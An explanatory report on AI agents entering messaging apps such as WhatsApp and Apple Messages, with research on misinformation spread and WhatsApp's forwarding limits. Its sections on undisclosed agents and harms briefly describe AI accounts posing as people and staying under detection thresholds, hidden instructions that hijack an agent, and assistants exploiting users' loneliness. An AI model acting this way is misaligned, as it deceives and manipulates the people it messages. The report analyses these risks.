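# Risks of general-purpose AI agents in mass messaging apps

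## What are AI agents in messaging apps, and how do they reach people?

A mass messaging platform is a service that very many people use to exchange private messages. The largest is Meta's WhatsApp, which reports three billion users. Other examples are Telegram, Apple Messages and SMS, the text system built into every mobile phone.

For most of their history, messaging apps connected people with each other and with business accounts that sent delivery notices and answered simple questions from a script. General-purpose AI agents are newer. They are AI systems that handle open-ended requests and can act on them, for example by browsing the web, buying things or sending messages. People can now message an agent from the same chat list they use for family and colleagues, and some agents can also read that list and write to the people in it.

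How many people receive a message depends on where someone posts it. A private chat has two people. WhatsApp raised its group limit to 1,024 members in 2022, and Telegram allows 200,000. All members of a group can normally post. In a channel, only the owner posts, and any number of people can follow. Recipients can usually forward a message, so a text first posted in a channel may reach a family group, where people receive it from a relative.

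### What encryption hides, and from whom

Personal chats on WhatsApp have end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message before sending it, and only the devices in the conversation can unscramble it, so neither WhatsApp nor Meta can read the text on the way. SMS has no such protection, Telegram offers it only in "secret chats" that users must choose to start, and Meta removed it from Instagram on 8 May 2026, as Malwarebytes' *Meta’s confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026) reported.

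Encryption hides the content of WhatsApp messages, but the company can see which phone numbers belong to which group, along with the group's name, description and picture. It uses this information to ban groups it suspects of abuse. It also estimates a user's country or city from their IP address and phone number. WhatsApp says it keeps no logs of who messages whom, but it can look this up once it has identified a problem, such as an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute and is probably automated. The company therefore polices behaviour far more than message content, and a long-running scam that sends messages at a human pace looks much like a friendship in the data it can see.

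Encryption also stops protecting a message once it reaches the phone. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the security company Lookout, says in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) that the devices at either end have to be able to read the message. Any other software with access to those devices can read it too. Even a careful user's messages are exposed if the person who received them backs up their chats without encryption, as Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* notes.

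WhatsApp does not count chats with businesses as end-to-end encrypted, because many companies store their WhatsApp messages with Meta, and several employees or an AI system may answer from one account. A business can also use what a customer tells it for marketing, including advertising on Meta.

### Four routes into a chat

An AI can enter a conversation as the platform's own assistant, as another company's assistant, as a delegate inside someone's account, or as an account that passes for a person. In practice, these differ mainly in their permissions.

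| Route | Example | Who can write first | Who can read the content | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform assistant | Meta AI, Muse | The user; Muse also makes suggestions once the user has set it up | The platform's owner, for whatever people send to the assistant, unless a private mode applies | The user, by not using it or by barring it from a chat |
| Third-party assistant | Poke | The user; on WhatsApp the company too, with a template | The assistant's company, and often its cloud host | The user, by blocking it; the platform, by withdrawing access |
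| Delegated agent | OpenClaw, ChatGPT's Apple Messages plug-in | The agent, to anyone its user could write to | The agent, and its maker depending on the settings | Only the user who installed it |
| Undisclosed agent | An AI-run account posing as a person | The agent | Whoever runs the account | Its operator; recipients can block it and the platform can ban it |

### Platform assistants

Meta AI is the chatbot in WhatsApp and Meta's other apps. By October 2025, more than a billion people a month were using it across these apps, according to the company's earnings call as reported in TipRanks' *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*. In WhatsApp, it sends no messages until a user or group member writes to it.

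In a group, though, one member's choice affects the rest. If a friend tags Meta AI in a shared chat and asks it a question, that exchange is no longer end-to-end encrypted and Meta may use it for training, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does*. Advanced Chat Privacy can keep the assistant out, but it is off by default and users must turn it on for each chat. Meta has also built Private Processing, a system that summarises private messages without Meta seeing them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) commits the company to keeping this optional. The same system underlies Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to Meta AI in conversations that WhatsApp says it cannot read.

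Muse can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Each user gets a separate virtual computer in the cloud, where the agent can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate, book travel and pay. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Unlike Meta AI, which only responds when addressed, Muse can also make unprompted suggestions once the user has consented, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The announcement does not specify whether those suggestions arrive in WhatsApp or only in the Muse app.

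A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Meta's AI agent Muse sends to the internet. Muse also asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and the user can disconnect any service. Meta promises to keep conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, pointed out that this promise is a policy and not a technical limit, at least until Meta ships a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, which it had scheduled for later in 2026.

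More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. A Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, says Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put daily users at about 25% of the people who had created a Muse, which would be some 2.5 million. Some weeks after launch, more than 3 million people were prompting Muse each week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. None of these counts separates people who message Muse in WhatsApp from people who use its own app, so they give only an upper limit on its use in chats.

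### Third-party assistants and the business API

Other companies' assistants usually come in through a business API, the programming interface through which companies send and receive messages by automated means. WhatsApp's version works like this, under the terms in Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* that took effect on 1 October 2026:

1. A company registers a phone number and an account with Meta. It may write only to people who have opted in to hearing from it.
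2. A customer writes to the company or calls it. This opens a 24-hour "customer service window", and each new message from the customer restarts the clock.
3. While the window is open, the company can reply in free text. A person can compose the reply, or an outside company's AI, or Meta's own Business Agent, which launched on 1 July 2026.
4. When the window is closed, or if the customer has never written, the company can send only a template. This is a message whose form Meta has approved beforehand and filed as marketing, utility (an order confirmation, say) or authentication (a login code). Templates can go out at any time.

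From November 2024 through September 2026, Meta did not charge businesses to deliver free-text replies written by a person or an outside company's AI. Since October 2026, it has given each business number 1,000 of these replies free each month and charged for every one after that. Since 1 August 2026, it has also charged a separate fee for replies from its own Business Agent, based on how much text the AI processes. For Brazil, Meta estimated a delivery charge of 0.68 US cents a reply, on top of roughly 2 to 9 cents for an outside AI to compose it. Beyond the free allowance, a thousand such replies would cost a business about $27 to $97.

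The template rule governs only the opening message, so it is a weaker barrier than it first appears. In Meta's own example, a business sends a marketing template reminding a shopper about an abandoned basket. The shopper asks whether the item comes in a small, which opens the window, and an AI takes over in free text. After a single reply, then, a person can receive messages whose wording Meta has not vetted. Businesses can also reach people through ads. Someone who taps an ad that leads to WhatsApp and sends a message counts as having written first, and the business can then message them without delivery charges for up to seven days.

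Meta also restricts general-purpose assistants, allowing them on this interface only where the law requires it to, currently the European Economic Area, Brazil and Türkiye, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*. Apple, by contrast, has approved Poke, an assistant from a startup called the Interaction Company of California, for Messages for Business, the channel through which iPhone users text companies. Poke launched publicly in March 2026, and the startup announced Apple's approval on 4 June. AppleInsider (2026) described Poke as the first third-party AI agent officially available on the channel. It answers emails, arranges dinners, sets reminders, checks users in for domestic flights and controls smart lights, all from an ordinary-looking text thread.

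Apple charges Interaction for each user, so it earns more as the assistant spreads. Apple can also cut off the assistant by withdrawing its approval. When Poke failed to answer messages on its first day, Christoffel hoped in *Apple’s Messages app on iPhone now has a third-party AI agent* that the cause was heavy demand and that Apple had not changed its mind. Neither report gives a number of users.

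### Delegated agents

A delegated agent needs no approval from the platform, because it reads or sends messages through its user's own account. OpenClaw is the best-known free example. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, first released it as Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer and uses an existing AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes how its writer connected his copy to WhatsApp and Telegram and gave it orders there. The agent found and installed transcription software to handle his voice memos, and later called him on the phone. An OpenClaw with access to a person's own WhatsApp account could do the same sort of work on that person's chats.

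By early 2026, more than 116,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars reflect developers' interest but are weak evidence of daily use. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) still described such agents as popular with programmers but not yet widely adopted.

ChatGPT's Apple Messages plug-in brings the same idea to a much larger company's customers. OpenAI released it on 20 August 2026 for every ChatGPT plan on Mac computers. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), it works with Apple's iMessage, SMS, and RCS, the successor to SMS. It can search old conversations, summarise a group chat, and draft and send replies. The OpenAI announcements described in these reports include no separate count of the plug-in's users.

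People use ChatGPT's Apple Messages plug-in by giving it instructions in the ChatGPT app; they cannot text it as a contact, as iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) explains. To install it, the user grants three broad system permissions, including access to the whole disk. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and builds no index of the archive. Conversations with ChatGPT, including any messages quoted in them, stay on the Mac unless the user chooses to store them in the cloud. By default the user approves each outgoing message, though Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* notes that the user can let ChatGPT send them automatically.

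Nobody asks the other people in those chats for permission. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy specialist whom Sataua interviewed, compared the plug-in to spyware for this reason. Richardson thought the word "a little too strong", because the feature is off by default and the owner of the Mac has to grant access. Even so, the other people in the chats get no notice and have no setting to change. People could always take screenshots of a chat, but a screenshot captures one exchange, while a search tool can go through years of them.

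A single product can blur the line between routes. Muse belongs to the platform's owner, but *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta employees said it had read Signal chats, as a delegated agent would.

### Undisclosed agents

The last route is the undisclosed agent, an AI-run account that passes for a person. Anyone with a phone number and access to a language model could in principle run one. The opt-in rule and the 24-hour window don't apply to it, and it can message any number it has without being contacted first. WhatsApp can detect it mainly through its behaviour, and an agent that types slowly and talks to a few dozen people would not trigger an alarm set for 1,000 messages a minute.

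An AI agent that replies on a user's behalf can mislead people almost as a scammer's invented persona does, even if no one intends to deceive. If a user lets ChatGPT answer friends automatically, the friends see the user's name and photograph above words the user may never have read. Unlike the scammer's persona, the account belongs to a real person who answers for it, but the recipient has no way to check this.

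### Four harms

Misinformation in private messaging is false content that people pass on to each other, whoever made it. Scams use deception to get money or access to accounts. Persuasion becomes a concern when an agent tries to change someone's opinions, especially if that person never asked to hear from it. Manipulation occurs when an assistant exploits its own user's trust or loneliness, perhaps to keep them talking or spending.

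These harms plausibly depend on different routes. People can forward a rumour without any agent, and an AI that helps write one need not be in the chat. Scammers gain most from accounts that pass for human, but an outsider might also trick an agent that acts for a user by hiding instructions in a message. Unsolicited persuasion depends on messaging people first, which WhatsApp's rules limit for businesses but an undisclosed agent can do without permission. An assistant can manipulate a user without any such permission, because the user has already chosen to talk to it. Evidence on each harm therefore needs to show which route the harm depends on, since limits on forwarding or bans on bulk accounts can do very little about an assistant that its user opens every day.

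## How much misinformation travels through private messaging, and how much of it is made with AI?

In the private WhatsApp groups that researchers have studied, false messages make up from about a tenth of the most heavily forwarded content, in a Colombian sample, to nearly a third, in an Indonesian one. Their share of everything people receive there is unknown but probably much lower, because heavily forwarded messages are only 1% to 1.5% of the traffic in the largest samples. AI-made items were rare among viral messages in 2023 and 2024, and there seems to be no count for private chats since then.

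### How researchers see into encrypted chats

WhatsApp cannot hand over messages it cannot read, so researchers need someone inside the chat. Each way of getting in distorts the picture differently.

Public groups are the easiest to study because anyone with an invitation link can join. Researchers search the web for links, join the groups and save the messages. But WhatsApp publishes no list of groups, so researchers can't draw a random sample. A study published by the Pulitzer Center covered 20 groups in the Indian town of Mandi, which probably had hundreds of political groups alone. Public groups are also unusual, because private ones carry the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages, according to *Synopsis* (2025), a proposal for detecting trends in encrypted chats without exposing the messages.

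Fact-checking organisations run tip lines, which are WhatsApp numbers where people forward messages they doubt. Comprova, a Brazilian fact-checking project, gathered about 100,000 messages this way around the 2018 election. The typical false message was a real photograph of ballot boxes, shown out of context with a claim of electoral fraud, according to Burgos's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*. Tip lines are useful as an early warning, since much content reaches them before it appears in large public groups, according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025). They can't be used to measure prevalence, because they miss both the rumours that people believe and the ordinary messages that people have no reason to report.

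A third way to study private groups is to get access through the people who run them. *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India* (2022) draws on a survey of party workers in the state of Uttar Pradesh and on images from 533 closed groups that those workers administered. Researchers could not have found these groups through public links, but the groups exist to campaign, so they are a poor guide to what most people see.

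Most of the figures below come from data donation, in which users consent to share their own chats. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes the tool researchers use to collect these donations. A surveyor visits people and explains the study, and those who agree scan a code with their phone, which links the tool to their account as it would link a laptop. The tool lists their groups and preselects those with at least four members and 15 recent messages. Donors can deselect any groups they want to keep private. The tool copies the past two months of messages and, if the donor allows it, the next two months as well. Software removes names and phone numbers and blurs faces in most pictures.

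Garimella and Chauchard rely heavily on anonymisation because only the donor gives permission, not the other people in the group.

Data donation gives the best view of ordinary private groups, but it has gaps. The tool excludes the smallest groups and all one-to-one chats, even when a donor offers them. Donors may hold back the groups that would most interest a researcher. People who are willing to link their phone to a stranger's software may also differ from those who refuse.

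### What 3,500 people's group chats contained

*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) analyzed chats donated by 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh. The team picked ten districts at random and then ten villages in each. Surveyors recruited residents until the sample matched the census on age, caste and religion, but did not try to match it on gender. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the team collected 5,158,879 messages from 5,953 groups. The median group had 104 members, so many of the groups were more like community forums than family chats.

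WhatsApp attaches a forwarding score to each message, and Liu and colleagues reported scores for about 4.8 million of them:

| Forwarding score | Messages | Share | Groups where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not forwarded) | 3,629,277 | 75.8% | 5,953 |
| 1 | 803,607 | 16.8% | 4,295 |
| 2 | 179,204 | 3.7% | 3,293 |
| 3 | 70,262 | 1.5% | 2,578 |
| 4 | 34,192 | 0.7% | 2,046 |
| 5 or more ("forwarded many times") | 74,037 | 1.5% | 2,364 |

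Three quarters of the messages were not forwards. The 74,037 viral messages appeared in 2,364 groups, so about 60% of the groups received none during the months in the sample. The score counts only the steps in a chain from one person to the next, so a widely shared message can still score low, for example if one party worker forwards it directly to hundreds of groups.

A professional fact-checker then reviewed all 2,019 viral items that had circulated between October and December 2023. The checker labelled 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech, 116 as political propaganda and 1,149 as ordinary content (advertisements, jokes, local news, religious messages and "good morning" greetings). The other 242 have no reported category. Misinformation made up 20% of all the items, or 23% of the 1,777 with a reported label.

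If 1.5% of messages are this heavily forwarded and a fifth of those are false, then viral misinformation makes up about 0.3% of the messages in these groups. This is approximate because the labels cover three months and count distinct items, whereas the scores count every copy. It also leaves out false messages that people typed themselves or that had travelled fewer than five steps, which Liu and colleagues did not label.

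### How far the false ones travel

Encryption hides who forwarded what to whom. Liu and colleagues could see only when an item first appeared in each group, and they reconstructed its path from those times.

The researchers matched copies of the same item using digital fingerprints that still work after someone crops a picture or saves it in another format. They dropped items that appeared in only one group and assumed that each group had received each remaining item from exactly one earlier group. The probability that group *u* passed an item to group *v* is proportional to e^(−Δ/α), where Δ is the delay between the two arrivals and α sets how fast the probability falls as the delay grows. A gap of an hour makes a link much more likely than a gap of a week. An algorithm then searched for the network of links that best explained all the items, allowing for some that came from outside.

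That produced only fragments of each path, because the sample included roughly 2% of the groups. To estimate the full paths, the team modelled each one as a complete tree in which every group passes the item to *b* others (the breadth) over *h* steps (the depth). They hid 98% of the groups at random, calculated what would remain, and chose the values of *b* and *h* that best reproduced the real fragment. The table below shows the average results. The last column is calculated from those averages with the formula for the size of such a tree, (b^(h+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

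| Type of message | Breadth | Depth | Groups in a tree of that shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | about 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | about 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | about 770 |
| Ordinary viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | about 530 |
| Unlabelled messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | about 170 |

The small differences in breadth multiply at every step. Accounting for group sizes, Liu and colleagues estimated that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as ordinary messages that were also viral. Misinformation had the smallest reach of the three harmful types. Video explained little of the gap. With format and forwarding score held constant, a misinformation label was associated with an extra 0.33 in breadth, compared with only 0.04 for being a video.

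Much of the fivefold figure comes from how the comparison was made. The fact-checker labelled only items that had already spread widely, while most of the "normal" messages had barely spread. It is fairer to compare viral items with other viral items, and the averages in the table are then about 1.5 times as high for misinformation. Even that doesn't show that falsehood makes a message spread, because nobody labelled the false messages that didn't spread.

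The depth estimate is the less reliable of the two. Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated cascades whose true shape they knew, again seeing only 2% of the groups. The estimate was off by 2% when the true depth was about ten steps, but 23% too high when it was about six. The WhatsApp trees have an estimated depth of less than five steps, which is closer to the range where the method did badly, and misinformation is only 0.09 steps deeper than ordinary viral content. However, the ranking held when the team varied the assumed sampling rate from 1% to 5%, and an error that affected every type of content equally would not create a gap between them. The claim that viral misinformation goes somewhat further than other viral content seems reasonable, but the exact multiple is much less reliable.

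### Other countries, and a warning about the percentages

Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, labelled 1,391 "forwarded many times" messages donated by three very different groups. Misinformation made up 26% of the viral messages from 31 young Hindu men in a village in Jharkhand, India, 30.5% of those from 74 Indonesian university students, and 10.5% of those from 75 Colombians in a database of research volunteers. None of these samples is nationally representative. For instance, the Colombian volunteers may lean left and be better educated than average, which could explain some of the difference.

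The topics of the misinformation varied by country. In the Indian village, 44% of it was anti-Muslim. The Indonesian students received a story about a student who died after eating chocolate on top of instant noodles. In Colombia, politics was the main topic, but people also shared a rumour about escaped convicts abducting children that has circulated in Latin America since 2016. Fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275 false items across the three countries, but people kept forwarding them. Group members almost never objected. Garimella and colleagues found at most one correction each in the Indian and Indonesian groups and none in the Colombian ones.

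They also warn that the share of misinformation among viral messages differs from its share of the messages a user encounters. In a village where a quarter of the viral messages are false, a false viral message may be only one in several hundred messages that people see. Exposure also depends heavily on which groups a person belongs to. In the Indian sample, caste and Hindu nationalist groups were 13% of all groups but accounted for 40% of the viral messages.

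No figure covers all messages, and the newest study of donated messages helps to explain why. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella) uses 5.5 million messages that 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh donated during India's 2024 general election. About 1% of them were viral, compared with around 10% of the political videos and 0.2% of the greetings.

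Nemani and Garimella tested whether AI models could label messages, since millions are too many to check by hand. The models recognised political content fairly well, but on misleading claims they scored 0.26 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The score rose to 0.54 after the researchers corrected for how rare such claims are. The 40 local annotators also struggled, reaching an agreement of only 0.3 to 0.5 in most categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some considered messages routine when Nemani and Garimella considered them plain misinformation. Any single estimate of how common misinformation is would therefore depend quite a lot on who labelled the messages.

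### Does seeing less of it change what people believe?

A field experiment in Brazil gives the best evidence on this. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, worked with more than 700 WhatsApp users in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election and tested what happened when people gave up the app's videos, images and audio. They targeted media because that is the form in which much information travels on WhatsApp, where a clip or a voice note is easier to pass on than a news article, as CSMaP's *Reducing exposure to misinformation* explains. (CSMaP is the New York University research centre behind the study.)

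Giving up media reduced the number of false rumours people saw, but it had little effect on whether they believed false news and did not make them less polarised.

This may be because voters had settled their views long before the last weeks of a bitter campaign, because they had heard the same rumours on television or from friends, or because a few weeks is too short for beliefs to shift. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Some evidence on polarisation points the other way. Research in India covered by VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their work, found that social media groups can improve voters' knowledge but may also increase polarisation.

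The result is a good reason to doubt that WhatsApp rumours swing large numbers of voters, but it is weaker evidence about rarer harms. An average effect close to zero across 700 people does not rule out one rumour doing terrible harm in one village. In India, mobs killed more than two dozen innocent people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, as Liu and colleagues recount.

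### How much of it is made with AI?

In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined just over 2,000 viral items from August to October 2023, which about 400 people in three villages in rural India had donated from more than 1,000 groups. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were recognisably AI-made. Most of these were images or videos, including pictures of a nonexistent grand new railway station in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk delivering hate speech against Muslims.

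Garimella found no AI-written text, but this is weak evidence that there was none. AI tools for writing Hindi were still immature, and people often cannot tell machine-written text from human writing. The donors were also a convenience sample.

Garimella thinks the number is low because producing content was never the main difficulty. India's ruling party, the BJP, already had people writing political messages and a huge network of WhatsApp groups for sending them. An image generator saves such an organisation some effort but doesn't bring it new readers. Garimella also thought AI might matter more for tailoring messages to particular people.

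Evidence from the 2024 Indian election fits this account. Near the end of voting, Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was made with AI, according to Interaksyon's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Fact-checkers there said most fakes were ordinary footage that had been edited or mislabelled. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported that a tip line for suspected deepfakes, which worked with 12 Indian media organisations, received fewer deepfakes during the election but more videos with synthetic audio. People submit only what they find suspicious, so the submissions can show which kinds of fakes were circulating but not how common they were.

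These figures are two or three years old, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. There seems to be no count of AI-made content in private chats from 2025 or 2026. Nemani and Garimella published in 2026, but the messages they studied date from 2024, and they did not label which ones were made with AI.

The closest recent evidence comes from outside private chats. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 fact checks of claims that may have involved AI, published by the charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026. People in the UK had seen the content tens of millions of times. This sample can't be used to estimate what share of misinformation is AI-made, because it includes only suspected AI cases that Full Fact chose to check.

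The 112 cases studied by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues show how hard it would be to count misinformation made with AI. Fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. Obvious glitches such as malformed hands have become less common, and fake audio is often hard to detect. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them.

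Repeating the Indian donation study today would probably turn up more AI-made pictures and clips. It would still miss most of what an AI agent writes, because the tool does not collect one-to-one chats, where people talk to assistants and where an undisclosed agent would approach a stranger. A message written for one reader is also unlikely to pass through five people, and if every recipient gets different wording, there are no matching copies to trace. The low counts from 2023 and 2024 are therefore evidence only about fakes that people forward to one another, not about how often an assistant gives its own user a false answer or an AI-run account lies to the person it is writing to.

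## Did WhatsApp's forwarding limits slow the spread of false messages?

The limits probably slowed the spread of false messages, but nobody has measured this directly. WhatsApp counted fewer forwards after tightening its limits, and a simulation on real networks of WhatsApp groups suggests that a lower cap delays a message's spread. Neither result shows how many false messages people stopped receiving. The limits apply only to the forward button, so people can get around them by saving a picture and sending it as a new message.

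### From 256 chats to one

Before 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to a very large number of chats at once. Chen (2019) put the cap at 256 chats in *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation*. Daniels, a WhatsApp vice president, wrote more loosely in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* (October 2018) that people could previously forward to everyone in their address book.

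In July 2018, after rumours about child abductors had led to a spate of lynchings in India, the Indian government warned WhatsApp that it might sue (Fortune, 2018). The same day, 19 July, the company announced a test that limited forwarding to five chats at once in India and 20 elsewhere. It also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures and videos for Indian users. In *More changes to forwarding* (2018), WhatsApp said the test was meant to keep the app private and intimate, and did not mention the killings. According to Time, the company was acting partly on the Indian government's demands.

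The cap became a political issue in Brazil during that October's presidential election. Some politicians wanted WhatsApp to raise it from 20 to 200, and others wanted it lower, Daniels wrote. Around the same time, fact-checkers received one false text about the vote count 541 times. It ended by asking readers to send it to "just 20 contacts", as Burgos recounts. That was the number the app then allowed in one action, but the match may be a coincidence, since chain emails had made similar requests since the 1990s.

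WhatsApp extended its Indian limit of five chats per forward to the whole world on 21 January 2019, after a six-month trial. Later that year, it began marking messages that had been "forwarded many times" with a double arrow. On 7 April 2020, it limited those messages to one chat at a time. WhatsApp said that users found the growing number of forwards overwhelming and that it could help misinformation spread. Hoaxes about the coronavirus were then spreading on the app, including one that blamed 5G phone masts. MacRumors reported that at least 20 masts in the UK were believed to have been burned or vandalised because of that theory.

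The latest change dates from spring 2022. Guiding Tech's how-to article *Why Can’t I Forward Messages on WhatsApp* says that a forwarded message can now go to five chats, of which only one can be a group. WABetaInfo, a site that follows test versions of the app, also reported that the new rule covered any message that someone had already forwarded. The Star's *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (2022), which used WABetaInfo as its source, described the change as a one-group limit on messages "forwarded many times". That can't be quite right, because those messages could already go to only one chat.

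The table shows how many people a user could reach by forwarding a message once if all the groups were full and no one belonged to more than one group.

| From | Cap on one forwarding action | Largest group | Most people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 chats | 256 | 65,536 |
| July 2018 | 20 chats (5 in India) | 256 | 5,120 (1,280 in India) |
| January 2019 | 5 chats | 256 | 1,280 |
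| April 2020 | 1 chat if "forwarded many times" | 256 | 256 |
| | 5 chats otherwise | 256 | 1,280 |
| Since 2022 | 1 chat if "forwarded many times" | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| | 5 chats, only 1 of them a group, if already forwarded | 1,024 | 1,028 |
| | 5 chats otherwise | 1,024 | 5,120 |

The larger groups that WhatsApp introduced in 2022 undid much of the reduction in reach that the forwarding caps had achieved in theory. Someone who forwards a new message to five full groups of 1,024 members can again reach 5,120 people, as many as under the 20-chat cap of 2018. Daniels reassured Brazilians in 2018 that a person would need more than 4,000 groups to reach a million people, but at the new size 977 groups would be enough.

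Daniels also wrote that most groups had about six people and that over 90% of messages in Brazil went from one person to another. Forwarding a message to five groups of six reaches about 30 people, so these maximums are irrelevant for most users. They matter for party workers and other activists, who belong to many large groups and forward to all of them.

### How a cap slows a rumour

WhatsApp can limit forwards without reading messages because each message contains a hidden counter called the forwarding score, according to WABetaInfo. The counter does not record who wrote or forwarded the message.

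The cap applies each time a user forwards a message, so someone who has sent it to five chats can select it again and choose five more. Time wrote in 2019 that the rule stopped anyone from forwarding a message more than five times, which is a common misreading. The rule makes mass forwarding tedious, but MacRumors noted in 2020 that people could still do it by repeating the steps manually.

Epidemiologists ask how many new people each infected person infects, and the same question works for chats. Suppose a rumour arrives in a group. The average number of new groups it reaches from there is

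R = m × p × k × s

where m is the number of members, p is the share of them who forward it, k is the number of groups each of them forwards it to, and s is the share of those groups that have not already seen it. The rumour grows while R is above 1 and dies out when R stays below 1.

In an invented example, one member of each 100-person group forwards a rumour to as many groups as a single action allows, and half of those groups have already seen it. With a cap of 20, each group passes the rumour to 10 new groups (R = 10), and the third round of forwarding reaches 1,000 new groups. With a cap of five, R is 2.5 and the third round reaches about 16. With a cap of one, R is 0.5 and the rumour fades. A cut from 20 to five can therefore greatly slow a rumour without stopping it.

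The cap doesn't affect someone who would forward a message to only three groups. It restrains the heaviest forwarders, and only if they don't forward the message again. In the Indian study of donated chats, collected after all these limits were in place, viral false items still spread from each group to an estimated 3.7 others.

The one-chat limit also applies late in a message's spread. If one member of every group forwards a new message to five new groups, it reaches 5 groups, then 25, 125, 625 and 3,125. Only the copies in the last round carry the double arrow, so 3,906 groups, counting the first, have the message before anyone meets the one-chat limit. The 2022 rule applies from the second forward. Under that rule, if people who receive the message one-to-one don't pass it on, it reaches only five new groups in each round, or 26 groups in total by the time the double arrow appears.

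The 2022 rule, the least publicised of the changes, may matter most for groups. It also covers far more traffic, since about a quarter of the messages in the Indian study had been forwarded at least once but very few had been forwarded many times. Garimella and Chauchard found that the share forwarded many times was similarly small in Brazil, at about 1%. There seems to be no published evaluation of the rule.

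### What a simulated epidemic showed

The main independent test of the five-chat cap is a simulation from 2019. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined 414 public political groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. They collected posts from 60 days before each country's national election to 15 days after it. They then linked any two groups that shared a member, to map the routes a message could take. In India the average group was linked to 70 others, and a message needed only about three hops to get from one group to another.

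They ran an epidemic on this network:

1. One randomly chosen user starts with a false message and shares it with some of the groups they belong to, up to a limit of 5, 20 or 256 groups.
2. Everyone in those groups now counts as exposed, meaning that they have received the message but not shared it.
3. Each exposed user has some probability of becoming "infected", which here means sharing the message in turn.
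4. The process repeats until everyone in the connected part of the network has shared it.

Low limits slowed the spread. In their results, Melo and colleagues reported a roughly tenfold reduction in speed. In their conclusion, they wrote that a cap of five could delay a message by up to a hundredfold compared with a cap of 256. But a message that people were very likely to share still reached the whole network quickly under any of the caps. When the chance of sharing was set at 10%, everyone had been exposed after 60 rounds regardless of the limit.

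The tenfold figure refers to the time a message took to reach every user, which depends heavily on the last few people reached. The caps made a smaller difference to the time until most people had seen the message, which matters more for misinformation.

The finding that the caps don't block a message also comes partly from the simulation's design. In the basic simulation nobody ever loses interest, so a message on a connected network eventually reaches everyone, whatever the cap. In the real groups, however, 80% of the images that appeared at least twice lasted no more than two days. If people stop sharing an image after two days, a long enough delay could work as well as a block.

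Melo and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which messages expire. Messages that lasted 100 rounds exposed more than half of all users, and those that lasted 150 infected nearly everyone. This shows that a long-lasting falsehood can spread widely under a forwarding cap of five, but they didn't run this version with caps of 20 or 256, so it can't show how many people the lower cap spared. Melo's doctoral thesis, *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2022), adds a version in which users become immune, again with the cap at five. It still concludes that the limits slow content down but don't keep it from going viral.

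WhatsApp had already imposed the cap of five when the team collected its Indian data, from March to June 2019, yet some images there appeared more than a thousand times and in over 100 groups. In a simulation paced by the real gaps between posts, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes, while reaching 80% of the Indonesian users took more than two weeks. The Indian groups also contained more automated, spam-like posting, which a cap designed to make forwarding tedious for people would do little to reduce.

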